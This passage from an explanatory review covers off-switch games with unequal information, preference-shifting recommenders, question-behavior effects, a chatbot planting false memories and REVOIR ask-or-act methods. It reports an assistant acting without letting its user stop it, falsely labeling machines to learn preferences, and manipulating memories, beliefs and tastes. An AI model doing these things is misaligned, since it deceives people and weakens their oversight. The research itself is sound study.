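Unequal knowledge also affects when an assistant should let its user stop it. In the original off-switch game, the user knows everything the assistant knows, so the assistant loses nothing by waiting for the user's decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side its own partial view of the situation. The assistant still chooses between acting, switching itself off and waiting for the user's decision, and waiting itself carries no penalty.

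In their File Deletion Game, a user wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant obtains code for the job that is equally likely to suit the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
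|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user must decide based only on her own version. Running unknown code has an average payoff of −1 on version 1.0 and +2 on version 2.0, so she allows it only on 2.0. The overall average payoff is $(-1+5)/4 = 1$.

The two do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Legacy code then runs on both versions, and the user still allows modern code only on 2.0, so the average payoff is $(3-1+5)/4 = 7/4$. This is the only optimal pair of strategies, so even when the assistant shares its user's exact goals and she is perfectly rational, it sometimes acts without giving her the chance to stop it. In a quarter of cases, it runs code that she would have stopped had she known what it was. If either could tell the other what they know, the code would run only where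 it fits, and the average would rise to 2.

### Why a better-informed user can be asked less often

A natural remedy would be to tell the user more, since the assistant acts alone only because she cannot see everything. Garber and colleagues show with a variant of the game that this can backfire. There are now three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| User's system | Type A | Type B |
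|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the user sees only the first digit of her version. If she has 1.0 or 1.1, running unknown code is worth −0.75 on average, so she stops it. If she has 2.0, she allows it. The assistant's best policy is to wait every time, which gives an average payoff of $(3+3)/6 = 1$.

If she can see the full version number, she can tell 1.1 from 1.0, so she allows code on 1.1, where type B is worth +3, and still stops it on 1.0. Those decisions are right for type B but wrong for type A, which does harm on 1.1 and some good on 1.0. The assistant therefore runs type A without asking and waits for her decision only on type B. The average payoff rises to $(1-2+3+3+3)/6 = 4/3$, but the assistant defers half as often.

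A designer could still require the assistant to wait every time. With the better-informed user, that would give a payoff of 7/6, which is more than the 1 they got before. Letting the assistant act alone would add only another 1/6, so in this example the user could keep her veto and lose little. One reason to accept that loss, which Garber and colleagues give, is that the model's payoff may not capture everything people want.

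Other simple remedies can also fail. Giving the assistant less information can make it defer less. Letting it send one more message can change it from always waiting to almost never waiting, even though another message after that would make it safe to always wait again. The exceptions are the extremes, where the user knows everything the assistant knows and it can always wait, or the assistant knows everything she knows and it never needs to.

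In all these examples, better information changes how often the assistant waits but never lowers the best joint payoff. Garber and colleagues derive the general result about payoffs for two cooperating players from a 2010 theorem by Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya. It holds only if "less informed" means that noise blurs each player's view without mixing the two views. Suppose each player sees one of two coins, and acting pays 2 if the coins differ and loses 1 if they match. The best average payoff is 0.75. If the user instead learns only whether the coins differ, and the assistant learns nothing, the best average rises to 1, although the two players together know less about the coins.

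### Users who don't work out why they were asked

These results depend on the user drawing inferences from the assistant's behavior. In the File Deletion Game, she can infer that the code is modern from being asked at all. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* models the human as the sender of signals, but here the assistant sends one too.

Garber and colleagues also consider a user who ignores this signal and judges every request by her own information alone. They cite experiments in which people who can't coordinate beforehand reason only one or two steps ahead. For such a user, more information can reduce the payoff:

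| What the user sees | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

The assistant sees whether case A or B applies. If the user can tell all three rows apart, she refuses in row 2, where acting is worth −0.5 on average, and the pair gets 1/3. If she can tell only whether she is in row 3, she allows the action in the other two rows. The assistant then asks her in case A and switches itself off in case B, and the pair gets 1/2. The assistant would therefore have a reason to keep her from telling rows 1 and 2 apart. But if she understood that it asks only in case A, the pair would still get 1/2 even if she could tell all three rows apart.

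Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, finds a similar failure when the user knows her own goals and the assistant knows how good its proposal is. A warehouse robot detects that a shelf bracket is about to give way, which makes its planned lift worth −840. The operator can't see this. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard and values a safe lift at 430, so the lift looks worth $0.7 \times 430 - 0.3 \times 840 = 49$ to her, and she would approve it even if asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the shelf collapses. If she knew that the robot asks only when it finds a hazard, she would stop the lift. Tong shows that she can learn this over repeated rounds, either from the outcomes or from the robot's requests.

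Even a user who tries to find the best joint strategy may fail. Finding one is NP-hard in the single-round off-switch game, so no known method is fast in every case, and it is harder still in partially observable assistance games generally. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* reports that in repeated games where the assistant sees only the human's actions, guaranteeing more than about 63% of the best joint result is computationally intractable. A designer therefore has to predict how people actually respond. *AssistanceZero* notes that the human models used in earlier work on assistance games can differ significantly from real behavior.

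The reassuring theorem about information also requires that there be only two players and that they share a goal. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) adds an attacker and shows that an informed AI can leave a defender worse off even though it shares the defender's goal, because the attacker anticipates what the AI will reveal and changes plans.

### Would the user agree to it?

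The assistant gains only when its user does, so none of this interference is hostile. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a user who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate, though less certain, beliefs about the world. But if the user in the cluster example trusts the GPU label, she believes something false. She also could not tell from the assistant's behavior whether it was mislabeling machines to help her or for worse reasons.

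Neither paper reports asking people whether they would accept being treated this way, but the examples differ in how well they work once the user is told what the assistant is doing. A user who knows that the assistant hides incompatible versions can use the short list with more confidence than before, while one who knows she is reading a summary can still follow it. Many people would probably accept both, particularly with a button to show the rest.

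The false label, by contrast, could still reveal what the user prefers after a general warning that labels may be false, because a user who wants a GPU still has reason to pick the machine labeled as having one if the label is sometimes true. It would not work if the assistant explained the false label at the moment of choice. A user who has been warned must also doubt every later list, a drawback that the example leaves out.

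The example also assumes that a user who picks a supposed GPU machine and gets a CPU machine loses at most the 1 she would have had from her preferred maker. If her job fails as a result and she loses a further $L$, an amount the assistant also doesn't know, the false label is worth $10.5 - 0.5L$ on average, and the true list is better once $L$ exceeds 9.

Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference. For the CUDA list, this would have almost no downside. On the cluster, a user who pressed the override would see two CPU machines and pick the maker she likes, so the assistant would learn nothing about her GPU preferences.

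## Questions and recommendations that change the person

The false GPU label revealed the user's preference without changing it. Most of the methods covered so far also assume that studying people doesn't change their goals. Psychologists have tested this assumption since at least 1980.

### Asking people what they will do

On the evening before the US election of November 1984, callers asked 60 students at Ohio State University by phone whether they knew where and when to vote. They also asked 32 of them, chosen at random, whether they expected to vote. All 32 said yes, and the callers asked for their most important reason. Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues (1987), in *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote*, report that 86.7% of these students voted, compared with 61.5% of the others. The figures leave out four students who said they had voted elsewhere.

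Psychologists call this the question-behavior effect, and it can mislead an agent that checks people's answers against what they do. Everyone in the first group said they would vote and 87% of them did, so the question looks like a good measure of intentions. But if only about 62% would have voted without being asked, part of the match between answers and behavior comes from asking the question. Greenwald and colleagues took the idea from a 1980 paper by S. J. Sherman. In one of Sherman's experiments, 31% of people who had first predicted whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for charity later agreed to do it, compared with 4% of people who had made no prediction.

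The voting result is fragile. In a companion experiment on registering to vote, the difference was about 10 percentage points and not statistically significant. After a standard correction for small samples, the voting result is not significant at the usual 5% level either, unless one tests only for an increase in voting. Nickerson and Rogers, in *Do You Have a Voting Plan?*, say that a later experiment with identical procedures failed to replicate it. J-PAL's *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States* describes a test in a New England town before the 2000 presidential primary. Callers asked some voters to predict whether they would vote, some to give a reason to vote, and some to do both. None of these questions changed turnout.

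Reviews that pool many trials find a much smaller effect than the 1984 experiment's, which is about 0.77 standard deviations by the usual conversion.

| Review | Trials or tests | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues, questions about intentions or predictions | 116 | 0.24 |
| The same, after a correction for unpublished studies | 116, plus 18 imputed | 0.15 |
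| Miles and colleagues, health behavior | 43 | 0.06 |
| Miles and colleagues, trials without a preregistered plan | 37 | 0.09 |
| Miles and colleagues, trials with a preregistered plan | 6 | −0.02 |

The first two rows come from Wood and colleagues' *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, and the others from Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues' *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (2020). An effect of 0.06 would raise the share of people who do something from 50% to about 52.5%. Preregistering a trial means publishing its plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to choose a flattering outcome later or hide a null result. The lack of any effect in the six preregistered trials suggests that selective reporting accounts for much of the average effect in the others. But the six trials' results conflict, and one trial, on bowel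 cancer screening, supplied two thirds of the participants. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a commentary on Wood and colleagues' review, call the case for using the effect in public health "currently limited".

The evidence therefore suggests that a single neutral question changes most people's behavior very little, but it may still affect them in other ways. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* cites randomized studies in which people who filled in questionnaires about the consequences of illness reported more anxiety than those who did not. *The mere-measurement effect of patient-reported outcomes* (2025) notes that the trials it reviewed looked only for ways to exploit the effect of questionnaires, not for possible harms. A household robot that judges the effect of its questions only by counting them would treat a question about a vase and one about a terminal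 illness as equally harmful.

### A chatbot that interviews witnesses

In most of these trials, nobody responded to the answers. A chatbot's reply to an answer can affect what people remember. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery and assigned 50 to each of four groups. Three groups then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which assumed something false. One asked whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. All four groups then took a memory test and repeated it a week later. The table gives the average share of the five false details that people said they remembered.

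| Group | Interview | Straight afterward | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | The 25 questions on a form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | The same questions, one at a time | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | The same questions, with GPT-4 commenting on each answer | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted chatbot did not produce significantly more false memories than the form, so the generative chatbot's comments seem to matter more than the chat window. When one participant agreed that there was a camera where the car stopped, the generative chatbot told them they were correct and explained how useful the footage would be. When another doubted that any robber had a tattoo, it replied that this answer did not match the records, and the participant later reported having seen a tattoo. People who used the generative chatbot were also about twice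 as confident in their false memories as the control group, and remained more confident a week later.

The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to reinforce the false details, so the experiment shows what a chatbot can do to a witness, not how often ordinary assistants do it. But a similar sequence could happen without such an instruction. An assistant might put its own wrong guess into a question, and the user might go along with it. The assistant might then agree with the user, as language models tend to do, and record its own mistake as confirmed.

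People in the control group had no misleading interview, yet their false memories nearly doubled in a week, and the difference between the generative chatbot and the control group fell from 25.6 percentage points to 16.4. The memory test had asked them about the false details, including whether they had seen a robber with a tattoo, so the test itself may have planted some of these memories. Chan and colleagues suggest that people confused what they had seen with later suggestions or their own imagination.

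*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) studies beliefs instead of memories. In four studies, people named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a language model argued either for or against it. Afterward, the researchers told participants whether the model had deceived them, and a second conversation corrected every false claim. The researchers could correct these claims because they knew the model might have misled people and checked what it had said, but an assistant that misleads someone by accident has no reason to check.

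### Recommenders that learn by trying things on people

A recommender system, such as the software that picks the next video on a website, can learn whether someone likes cooking videos by showing them a few and checking whether they click. Engineers call this exploration.

A recommended video can change the taste it is meant to reveal. Suppose someone clicks on 20% of angry political videos at first, and each one they see raises this rate by 1 percentage point. After 30 videos, the rate is 50%, but the system has recorded clicks on about 34.5% of the videos shown, which matches neither the person's original rate nor their current one. More data usually improves an estimate, but here each extra video moves the person further from the taste the system set out to measure.

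Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose forecasting such changes before a company deploys a new recommender. Their method has three steps:

1. Describe a person's tastes at time $t$ by a list of numbers $u_t$ and an item by a list $x$, so that the item's value to the person is $u_t^{\top}x$. Assume that people are exponentially more likely to choose items they value more.
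2. Train a neural network on records of what people saw and chose. Nobody can observe $u_t$ directly, so the researchers train the network to infer tastes that would explain each person's next choice.
3. Let the new recommender interact with the network instead of with people. The recommender offers a list, the network simulates a choice, and the cycle repeats. The designer can then see where people's tastes would go.

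The designer compares this forecast with changes that seem safe. Carroll and colleagues use two baselines. One is no change at all, and the other is the change that would occur if a recommender offered items at random, which they call a natural preference shift. They then train the recommender to maximize, at each step, the expected value of

$$\hat r_t(u_t) + \nu_1\,\hat r_t(u_0) + \nu_2\,\hat r_t(u_t^{\text{random}}).$$

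Each term scores the same chosen item. The first uses the tastes the person has by then, the second uses the tastes they started with, and the third uses the tastes they would have had under random recommendations. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the second and third terms count.

The researchers tested this on simulated people. A "myopic" recommender plans only for the next choice, while a long-term one plans for the whole interaction.

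| Tastes used for scoring | Myopic | Long-term | Myopic, penalized | Long-term, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Judged by the tastes it helped create, the ordinary long-term recommender scores best, but it scores close to zero when judged by the tastes people started with. Penalizing it reverses this and cuts its score on current tastes by about 30%. The bottom two rows improve partly because the researchers trained the penalized systems on those measures, so the table shows that the training worked but not that real people would be better off. The researchers also designed the simulation so that a long-term system would gain by changing people's tastes, and they say nobody has yet measured how much manipulation occurs in practice.

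The network's forecasts were least reliable for the ordinary, manipulative recommender, where accuracy mattered most. When the researchers trained both long-term recommenders on the network instead of on the simulated people, the network estimated this recommender's total score at 7.17, when the true score was 3.36. For the penalized recommender, it estimated 15.15 against a true 15.52. It ranked the two correctly but greatly underestimated the harm from the manipulative one.

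Random recommendations, which are pure exploration, also changed people's tastes in the simulation, in roughly the opposite direction from the ordinary recommenders. A company that explores at random therefore still influences its users, even though it doesn't choose the direction. The forecasting network also works best with records from many different recommenders, so the method relies on earlier experiments on users to avoid some later ones.

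### Whether the earlier or the later person should judge

Carroll and colleagues' penalty combines three sets of tastes without deciding which is right. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, take up that question. In their model, unlike an ordinary assistance game, the agent's action $a_t$ can change the human's goal $\theta$ as well as the state of the world:

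$$\mathcal T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

Each $\theta$ has its own reward function, so the person may score the same event differently before and after $\theta$ changes. In the main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He scores the first at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

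The same disagreement can arise when a system acts only to learn what someone likes. Suppose a streaming service picks a film for a viewer on each of ten evenings. She scores a comedy at +1 and a horror film at −2. The service can show her comedies throughout, or try a horror film on the first evening. The trial has a 50% chance of leaving her tastes unchanged, in which case the service goes back to comedies. Otherwise she comes to love horror and scores it at +3 from then on, so the service shows her only horror.

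| Tastes used for scoring | Comedies only | Trial, tastes unchanged | Trial, tastes changed | Trial, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those she started with | 10 | 7 | −20 | −6.5 |
| Those she has each evening | 10 | 7 | 25 | 16 |
| Those she ends up with | 10 | 7 | 30 | 18.5 |

The trial is a bad idea by her earlier tastes but well worth running by her later ones. More data would not resolve this disagreement, because everything that happens is the same in all three rows.

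A service that assumes tastes are fixed would conclude that half of such viewers had liked horror all along and that the trial had revealed it. Its viewing records could look the same whether the trial revealed the taste or created it. If the viewer had misjudged what she would enjoy, the last row is correct and the first only repeats her mistake. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that Bob's story can be changed to make the influence seem desirable without altering the mathematics. Many people would think differently about the trial if it introduced the viewer to opera, or to online gambling, instead of horror.

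Each choice of which preferences to judge by has its own problem. If the person's final preferences are used, almost any influence that leaves the person satisfied can be justified. Carroll and colleagues compare this to training language models on human ratings, since people rate a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

A system that follows people's initial preferences may trap them in those preferences. If Bob is already a believer when the system first encounters him, it would keep him one, and would convert him back if he changed his mind. Such a system can also make people unhappy. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. The system would urge him to become a poet and then keep him in that life.

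Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. One uses the preferences people would have developed without the system, much like the default policy that stops an agent from rigging what it learns. This leaves out helping people develop in ways they would not have managed alone. Another forbids any influence on preferences, which in most of the examples leaves the system with nothing to do. A designer could also treat one set of preferences as correct, but would then have to defend that choice.

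Limiting how far ahead the system plans helps in some cases. If the streaming service scores each evening by the viewer's tastes at the time, the trial raises its total score only if it plans more than four evenings ahead. But a service with a shorter horizon would also skip trials that the viewer would have welcomed, and it might still use clickbait, which gets a click now and disappoints people later. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored planning over longer periods.

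The strictest objective permits a policy only if it does at least as well as inaction according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. The horror trial fails because, by the viewer's initial tastes, it scores −6.5 and comedies score 10. The rule resembles the household robot's "unknown means locked", but it applies to changes in the person rather than the furniture. In Bob's case, it also leaves inaction as the only choice. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious. They remain guardedly optimistic because people help one another without having solved this problem.

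For a trial like this one, the viewer's initial preferences may be less restrictive than the table suggests, because they can include a wish to try new things. A viewer who has asked the service to surprise her has endorsed the trial, even though she expects to dislike the film. Her request justifies the trial better than her enjoyment afterward does, but it doesn't show that she would have agreed to become someone who watches nothing else.

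### Learning people's weaknesses

To predict how its actions will change people, a system has to learn where they are easy to influence. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that this knowledge is more dangerous than knowledge of what people value. A system that pursues its own goal and knows only people's irrationalities can get what it wants only by exploiting them, whereas one that knows only their values has to offer them something they want in return.

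A person's behavior results from both their values and their irrationalities, and different combinations can produce the same behavior. Someone who watches a series until three in the morning may love it, or may be unable to resist a cliffhanger. Gorman and Armstrong therefore say that a system cannot deduce values from behavior without extra assumptions about how people think and what counts as a mistake.

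They illustrate the danger with a simulated recommender that picks one of 1,000 videos each day and gets a reward if the user watches it to the end. Five features of each video relate to the user's preferences and five to irrationalities, such as a weakness for cliffhangers. The probability that the user finishes a video is

$$e^{-\Delta_R^2-\Delta_p^2},$$

where $\Delta_R$ measures how far the video is from the user's preferences and $\Delta_p$ how far it is from their irrationalities. Watching it is worth $10-100\Delta_R^2$ to the user, with 0 standing for whatever else they might have done with the time.

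A system that knew both the users' preferences and their irrationalities got them to finish about 77% of its videos, but they lost about 2.4 on average compared with doing something else. A system that always chose the video users would most prefer got them to finish only 46%, and they gained about 3. A system that started out knowing only the users' preferences did the least harm at first, then did more as it learned their irrationalities. One that started out knowing only the irrationalities became less harmful as it learned their preferences.

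This outcome follows largely from the assumptions that the system gets a reward for completed views and that exploiting an irrationality gives the user nothing. Initial knowledge affected how soon a system did harm, but all the systems that pursued completed views moved towards the same loss of 2.4. The system that did users good had a different objective. The simulation is therefore a stronger argument for changing what a recommender maximizes than for keeping information from it.

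Knowing people's weaknesses can also protect them, as with the leading question about the box of papers. An interviewer who didn't know that witnesses are suggestible would record the tattoo as a fact. Gorman and Armstrong would prefer a system to learn values directly instead of first learning biases and then inferring values from behavior. But they point out that people often don't state what they really want, so a system that relied on direct answers would still need a model of how those answers go wrong.

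### Experiments nobody agreed to

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people to find out whether other people's moods affected theirs. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). Facebook's software hid some of the posts by friends that contained positive words from one group, and some that contained negative words from another. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. The largest effects were 0.02 standard deviations, a third of the average effect Miles and colleagues found for asking people a question. The researchers argued that even tiny effects matter across so many people.

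Facebook did not tell the users about the experiment. The paper treated their acceptance of the company's data-use policy as consent. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, did not apply its own ethics rules, because Facebook had collected the data. After public criticism, the journal published a statement of concern that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out. Critics also doubted that counting words in posts measures how people feel.

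Facebook's defenders replied that the company's software determines what people see every day, and that engineers often change it without studying the effect on anyone's mood. If an untested change made everyone's feed gloomier, it would affect far more people for far longer than the experiment did, and people might never find out. Carroll and colleagues (2022) make the related point that choosing a recommender also means choosing how to influence its users. The legal scholar Michelle Meyer uses the term "A/B illusion" for people's tendency to object to comparing two policies when they would accept either one untested.

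This defense is strongest when a company compares two feeds it would be willing to give everyone. It is weaker when one version exists only to produce information, as when software hides cheerful posts to see whether people become less cheerful. The defense justifies running experiments but not keeping them secret, since a company could let people opt out or tell them afterward. Chan and colleagues also hid the purpose of their study, but their participants had agreed to take part in research, and a university committee had approved the study.

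Machines now choose some experiments themselves. Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, say that autonomous experiments on users raise urgent questions because large populations depend on the infrastructure involved, such as transportation. Earlier experiments also aimed to influence users, and Microsoft's *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation* (2016) describes them as efforts to "provoke changes" in users' behavior. The Facebook study had a hypothesis, a fixed length and researchers who could have submitted a plan for review. An exploring recommender may choose a new test for each person every few minutes. A committee could not review every test, but it could limit which items the system may test, on whom and how often. *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that social media and generative AI constantly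 experiment on people without the institutional checks that medical research adopted after its abuses.

Consent is harder to obtain when an experiment can change what people want. A viewer who came to love horror through a streaming service's trial would probably approve of the trial afterward, although she might have refused it beforehand. If a company surveys users only after an experiment, the experiment may have changed their answers. Asking first avoids this, but a system that chooses its tests as it goes cannot describe them in advance, so people can agree only to a general kind of test. When a robot car tests a driver in the next lane by nudging toward that lane, the driver has no chance to consent at all.

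## Language-model assistants that must ask, act or investigate

A language-model assistant can usually talk to the person it works for, so unlike the robot car, it can ask before acting. It can also act on its best guess and let the user correct it, or look for the answer in the user's files. In September 2026, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues published REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), a method for choosing between asking and acting. It runs on an ordinary language model and needs no extra training.

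### How REVOIR decides

Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a story with several film and television versions. The assistant goes through these steps:

1. It lists five things the user might mean, such as the 1947 film or the 1994 remake, and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. It then rescales the scores to sum to 1 and uses them as its belief.
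2. It drafts an answer and rates how well that answer would serve a user with each intention.
3. It drafts five clarifying questions. For each question, it simulates the reply of a user with each intention, updates its belief and drafts a new answer.
4. If the user will be able to correct its answer, it also simulates the corrections and its second attempt.
5. It asks the best question only if asking is worth more than answering, after subtracting the cost to the user of reading and writing the messages.

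Let $R(b)$ be the expected score of the answer the assistant would give with belief $b$, let $b'$ be its belief after the user's next message, and let $C$ be the cost of a message. The two values are

$$V^{\text{act}}(b) = R(b) + \mathbb{E}\big[R(b') - C(\text{correction})\big],$$

$$V^{\text{ask}}(b) = \mathbb{E}\big[V^{\text{act}}(b')\big] - C(\text{question}) - C(\text{reply}),$$

and the assistant asks if and only if $V^{\text{ask}} > V^{\text{act}}$. The second term of $V^{\text{act}}$ is zero when the user accepts the answer, and it disappears if the answer ends the conversation. The paper uses "value of information" for the whole expected value after a reply, whereas Howard's original term refers only to the gain over acting now.

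As an invented example, suppose the assistant puts 60% on the 1947 film and 40% on the remake. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, a question and its reply together cost 0.1, and a correction costs 0.05. If the answer ends the conversation, answering is worth 0.6 and asking is worth 0.9, so the assistant asks. If the user can correct it, answering is worth

$$0.6 + 0.4 \times (1 - 0.05) = 0.98,$$

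so it answers at once. A question takes up the user's time on every occasion, but a correction does so only when the first answer was wrong.

REVOIR looks only one exchange ahead, so it can undervalue a question that becomes useful only after a second question. Similarly, Krueger and colleagues' agents would have stopped making observations too early if they had valued them one at a time.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had already tested a similar comparison on the game 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives without any tuning.

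### When the most informative question is useless

Other methods choose questions by information gain. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) argues for this because language models tend to ask safe, generic questions that reveal little unless they are explicitly rewarded for reducing uncertainty. Developers train them mainly to answer questions, not to judge when to ask them.

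Information gain does push a model towards specific questions, but they can be the wrong ones. Suppose a user tells an assistant to email the quarterly report to Sam. The report could be for any of four equally likely purposes, but the assistant would send the same file for all of them. The user knows two people called Sam, and the assistant is 80% sure which one the user means. Sending the report to the right Sam scores 1, and to the wrong one 0.

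| Question | Information gain | Expected score after the reply | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the report for? | 2 bits | 0.8 | 0 |
| Which Sam do you mean? | 0.72 bits | 1 | 0.2 |

An assistant that maximizes information gain asks about the purpose, even though the answer wouldn't change what it does. An assistant using REVOIR asks which Sam the user means, provided the penalty for asking is less than 0.2. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that REVOIR becomes the information-gain method if a designer ignores all penalties and replaces the score for a good answer with the logarithm of the probability the assistant assigns to the true intention.

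*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds this distinction into a benchmark called Ask2Decide. Each task is an optimization problem with some facts missing, and the value of a missing fact is the regret that can arise if the agent never learns it. The benchmark includes controls, called twins, for facts that leave the best plan unchanged. A simulated person knows the missing facts but answers only questions about specific objects, so an agent cannot ask for everything at once.

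### Two tests with simulated users

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions like the one about Santa. The language model GPT-4o-mini played the user, who had a particular meaning in mind, and also graded the final answer from 0 to 1. In half the trials the assistant's answer ended the conversation, and in the other half the user could correct it up to five times. The table shows results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. In these results, REVOIR and the information-gain method penalized messages only beyond 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user. ReAct is a common way of prompting a model to alternate between reasoning and acting.

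| Method | Questions, if the answer is final | Grade | Questions, if the user can correct | Corrections | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 0.568 |
| Information gain | 1.96 | 0.526 | 2.24 | 1.39 | 0.560 |
| REVOIR | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.564 |
| Knows the right answer | 0 | 0.619 | 0 | 0 | 0.619 |

The grades are close together, but REVOIR asked about half as many questions as ReAct. It was the only method in the table that asked fewer questions when the user could correct it. With larger models, REVOIR gave better answers than ReAct when the answer was final. The information-gain method came close but asked more questions.

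More reasoning did not make models better at asking questions. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct above its low setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved little and unevenly. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. The researchers think the models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to check whether they have understood the request.

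Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite beat every method that asked questions when it answered directly with some reasoning. When asked about Santa, it listed the actors from several versions of the film. The grading did not penalize long answers, and many users would be happy with a short list. But an assistant that acts on the world often can't cover several interpretations at once, because it can't both delete a folder and keep it.

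The second test used ADAPT, a benchmark set in a simulated household with more than 230 objects. The assistant had to prepare a meal for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. Its score was the share of those preferences it satisfied. With REVOIR, the assistant had to ask all its questions before cooking, while the other methods allowed questions along the way.

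| Method | Known users | New users | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2.3–2.4 |
| Fine-tuned policy | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5–9.8 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22.2–22.4 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR, with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2.0–2.1 |
| Knows the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

The fine-tuned policy had trained on the known users, and REVOIR's examples described the same users. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences while asking about a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned policy, and it outperformed the assistant that always asked.

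The decision rule explains at most part of this improvement. The version of REVOIR in the table tracks each possible preference separately. Another version used the same rule but tracked complete sets of preferences. Without examples, it satisfied only 33–36%, no better than ReAct with a similar number of questions. Choosing good questions therefore helps only if the assistant can also use the replies well.

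No real user took part in either test. Nine people checked the first test by reading some of the conversations and saying whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user on 72 of 89 conversations. In ten of the other 17, the people were satisfied and the simulated user was not. Six of those ten answers looked fine but conflicted with what the user had meant, and a real user would probably not have corrected them.

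The results held when a fifth of the simulated user's replies were dismissive, such as "I don't remember exactly". But simulated users don't get tired of questions, and the paper's proof that a reply cannot make things worse assumes that questions change only what the assistant knows. As the trials on the question-behavior effect suggest, that assumption is often nearly true for a single neutral question, but less so for a conversation that confirms someone's false memories.

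### Acting first and correcting later

The finding that acting can beat asking also depends on how the first test counts mistakes. A rejected answer scores zero, and the test penalizes only messages over the word limit. This is reasonable for a question about a film, where the user loses a few seconds and then gets the right answer. The formal model lets a designer add a penalty for wrong actions, and an assistant that can change files would need one.

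Suppose a user tells an assistant to get rid of the old drafts. The user might mean either of two folders, and the assistant is 90% sure which. It can archive a folder or permanently delete it. Clearing the right folder scores 1 point, asking subtracts 0.1, and correcting a mistake subtracts 0.3. The other folder contains work the user needs, and losing it permanently subtracts 20.

| What the assistant does | If its guess is right | If its guess is wrong | Average |
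|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which folder | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Archives, and the user notices every mistake | 1 | 0.7 | 0.97 |
| Archives, and the user notices 90% of mistakes | 1 | −1.37 | 0.76 |
| Deletes permanently | 1 | −19.3 | −1.03 |

Archiving without asking is the best choice if the user always notices a mistake in time to restore the folder. Permanent deletion is the worst choice, even though the assistant is just as sure of its guess, because a correction can't bring the files back. Asking is better than permanent deletion whenever the lost files are worth more than 0.7.

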